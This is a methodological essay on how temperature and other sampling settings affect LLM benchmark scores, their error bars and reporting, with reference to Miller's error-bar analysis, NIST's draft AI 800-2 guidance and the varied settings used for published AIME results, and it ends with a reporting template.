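Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise that sampling adds to scores, unless the aim is to study the model at the lower temperature. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. A score can then be wrong because the test contains unusually easy or hard questions, or because the decoder draws unusually good or bad answers. Greedy decoding removes the error from drawing answers, but it can increase the error from the choice of questions.

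In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its probability of being right at T = 1 ranges evenly from 0 to 1. The variance of these probabilities across questions is 1/12. Drawing one answer per question adds another 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At T = 0, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every probability below it becomes 0, so the variance across questions alone is 1/4. The total is the same as before, but drawing more answers can no longer reduce it. For a test of 100 questions, Miller's formulas give these standard errors:

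| Method | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, any number of answers | 5.0 |
| T = 1, one answer per question | 5.0 |
| T = 1, two answers per question | 4.1 |
| T = 1, four answers per question | 3.5 |
| T = 1, six answers per question | 3.3 |
| T = 1, exact probability of the right answer | 2.9 |

Lowering the temperature can also change the quantity the evaluator is trying to measure. If a model's chances of answering each question correctly at T = 1 range evenly from one third to 1, its average score is 67% at T = 1 and 75% under greedy decoding.

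Greedy scores hardly change when someone repeats the test on the same questions, which helps engineers check whether a software update has broken anything. But Miller is concerned with how well a score predicts results on new questions, and a second identical set of answers adds no information about that.

For the same reason, ten answers to each of 30 questions shouldn't be counted as answers to 300 different questions. Miller calculates the standard error from the 30 question averages. When two models answer the same questions, he also recommends analysing the difference between them on each question, because some questions are easy or hard for both. In his example, where the two models' success rates have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance of the estimated difference by a third.

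### The developer's recommended setting

Using each developer's recommended setting requires no search and avoids imposing one temperature on models that need different ones. Developers know how they trained their models, and because many users follow their advice, the score also reflects the performance those users will get. When a developer has locked the settings, its default is the only setting outside evaluators can test.

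But a developer may have chosen the setting for something other than accuracy, such as a pleasant writing style. It may also have picked the setting that scored best on a popular test, in which case anyone who uses that test inherits the tuning bias. Or it may have copied the setting from an earlier model. Hochlehnert and colleagues list seven models that other teams trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B with reinforcement learning. Those teams tested all seven on the AIME at T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95, the values DeepSeek had used for the original. But a model can need a different temperature after further training. The developers of Polaris-4B-Preview recommend T = 1.4, while Alibaba recommends 0.6 for Qwen3, the model they started from.

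Evaluators can avoid the inherited bias by using questions written after the developer published its recommendation. They can also try a few other temperatures on tuning problems. If the recommended setting gets 60% on several hundred of these problems and the best alternative gets 61%, the choice hardly matters. If the alternative gets 75%, the evaluator should report scores for both settings on the final problems.

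### Reporting several settings

Publishing results at several settings lets readers find those for the setting they use, whether they run a customer service application at T = 0.2 or generate 100 programs at T = 1. Song and colleagues criticise the common practice of testing one output per question and omitting the standard deviation, which hides how much a model's performance varies in use. The dispositional view of capabilities supports going further and describing how success changes with temperature. Voudouris and colleagues would describe a capability by a curve that relates success to task difficulty, or by a number read off that curve. An evaluator could do the same with temperature, for example by reporting the highest temperature at which a model keeps 90% of its best accuracy.

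Repeated runs can show differences between agents that an average hides. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US guidance, draws on a study that ran agents five times on each task. The comment contrasts agents that always fail on the same tasks with agents that fail on different tasks each time. Suppose one agent always solves the same 70 tasks out of 100, and another has a 70% chance of solving each task. Both average 70%, but a company can assign the 30 tasks the first agent fails to a person, while it can't know in advance which tasks the second will fail. Testing only with greedy decoding could hide this difference, because it would in principle make both agents' results repeatable.

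The main objection to reporting over a range of settings is the amount of sampling required. Ten answers to each of 500 questions at seven temperatures and three values of top-p come to 105,000 answers per model, compared with 5,000 at a single setting. The results may also not settle which of two models is better, because their score curves can cross. And a reader who takes the highest point on a published curve as the model's true ability makes the same mistake as an evaluator who tunes the settings on the test questions.

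A smaller set of results can meet most of these objections. Testing three settings, such as greedy decoding, the recommended setting and T = 1, would often reveal whether a model is sensitive to temperature. The evaluator can name one of them as the main result before running the test, which avoids picking the best one afterwards. If the budget allows more temperatures, the evaluator can fit a smooth curve to all the results, as Orly and colleagues did, which makes a peak produced by chance less likely. Averaging over the settings is a bad idea because the average depends on which settings the evaluator includes. If a model's accuracy collapses at T = 2, adding tests at 1.9 and 2.1 will lower its average even though the model hasn't changed.

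### Official guidance and published results

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, its draft guidance on benchmark tests, on January 30, 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and preliminary, and invited comments until March 31. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and not generalising beyond what a test covers. In AI 800-3, which covers the statistics in more detail, NIST used results from 22 models on three benchmarks and found that a more elaborate statistical model often measured the uncertainty in scores more precisely than current methods.

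According to Princeton University's comment, AI 800-2 sets out four principles for designing a test: comparability, external validity (results should carry over to real use), cost control and performance optimisation. Comparability and low cost favour one fixed sampling setting, external validity favours the setting that users will have, and optimisation favours a search for the best one. The Princeton researchers want NIST to add reliability as a fifth principle. They object that the draft treats the number of attempts per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and they would make repeated attempts a basic requirement.

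In July 2026, the International Network published guidance that builds on the NIST draft. The Network tells evaluators to "document and justify" their choice of temperature, top-p and top-k, but doesn't prescribe values. It also asks them to record the reasoning effort, the company that served the model, and any settings they tried and rejected. The company matters because two companies may run the same model with different numerical precision or limits on text length.

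Developers have used widely different settings even on the same exam. Hochlehnert and colleagues collected the settings used for published scores on the 2024 AIME, and the table shows some of them.

| Model | Temperature | Top-p | Runs | Length limit, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, four sizes | 0.6 | 0.95 | 64 | 32,768 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 0.6 | 0.95 | 16 | 32,768 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 5 | 32,768 |
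| LIMR | 0.4 | 0.95 | 4 | 3,072 |
| s1.1-32B | 0 | not given | 64 | 32,768 |
| LIMO | 0 | 1 | 1 | 32,768 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3,000 |

DeepSeek's 64 runs at T = 0.6 give a precise average for these 30 problems. But the 64 runs of s1.1 may add little to a single run, because they used greedy decoding, which in principle gives the same answers every time. The length limits also differ by a factor of more than ten, and a short limit can cut off a model before it reaches an answer.

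Chlebus (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluation*, counts between 15 and 82 benchmarks for each of seven models, including Qwen 3.5-122B and DeepSeek V3, and says that developers rarely share the prompts, scoring rules and sampling settings they used. The presentation promotes NVIDIA's evaluation software as a solution, so Chlebus has an interest in emphasising the problem. Still, without the settings, readers can't tell whether a two-point lead comes from a better model or a more favourable temperature.

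### Choosing a policy to fit the claim

An evaluator who wants to know the most a model could do on a dangerous task should optimise the sampling settings. The search should cover every setting available to the people who might misuse the model, including any decoder if they could obtain the weights. If the search misses the best setting, the result will understate the danger, which is usually a worse mistake than overstating it. Tuning bias doesn't matter if the model fails at every setting, because the best of 13 scores of zero is still zero. The evaluator should still report the number of tries at each setting, since 100 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 3%.

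To support a claim about how a product will behave, evaluators should use the product's own sampling settings. Harding and Sharadin would fix whatever the developer controls and vary what the user controls, which is usually just the prompt for a chatbot on a website. If the product samples its answers, evaluators should draw many answers to each prompt. The average describes typical performance, but the worst answers may matter more for safety.

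The right policy for ranking models depends on who will use the ranking. A buyer who will keep the default settings needs to see the models compared at those settings. A researcher who claims that one model is better at mathematics should tune both models' sampling settings with equal effort on one set of problems, then compare the models question by question on a new set. If the order changes between reasonable settings, the researcher should report this and not declare a winner.

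Evaluators who want to describe a model scientifically should report results at several settings. Testing a claim such as "larger models are less sensitive to temperature" requires results at more than one temperature. For one-token answers, evaluators can calculate the whole curve of performance against temperature from the model's probabilities, without generating any text.

### A reporting template

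Evaluators could give the necessary details in a short table like this one, which describes an invented model.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model X's accuracy on competition mathematics with one try, after tuning |
| Model and server | Version 2.1, 16-bit weights, run on our own computers |
| Decoder | T = 0.6, then top-p 0.95; no top-k or min-p |
| Reasoning and length | High effort; limit of 32,768 tokens, reached by 2% of answers |
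| Choice of setting | Best pass@1 among five temperatures on 200 separate problems; all five scores published |
| Test | 100 new problems, 16 answers to each, different random seeds |
| Main result | Pass@1 of 62%, with a standard error of 4 points calculated across problems |
| Other settings | 55% under greedy decoding, 60% at T = 1 |
| Grading | Final answers checked by a program; 50 checked by hand |
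| Data | All answers, seeds and scores for each problem published |
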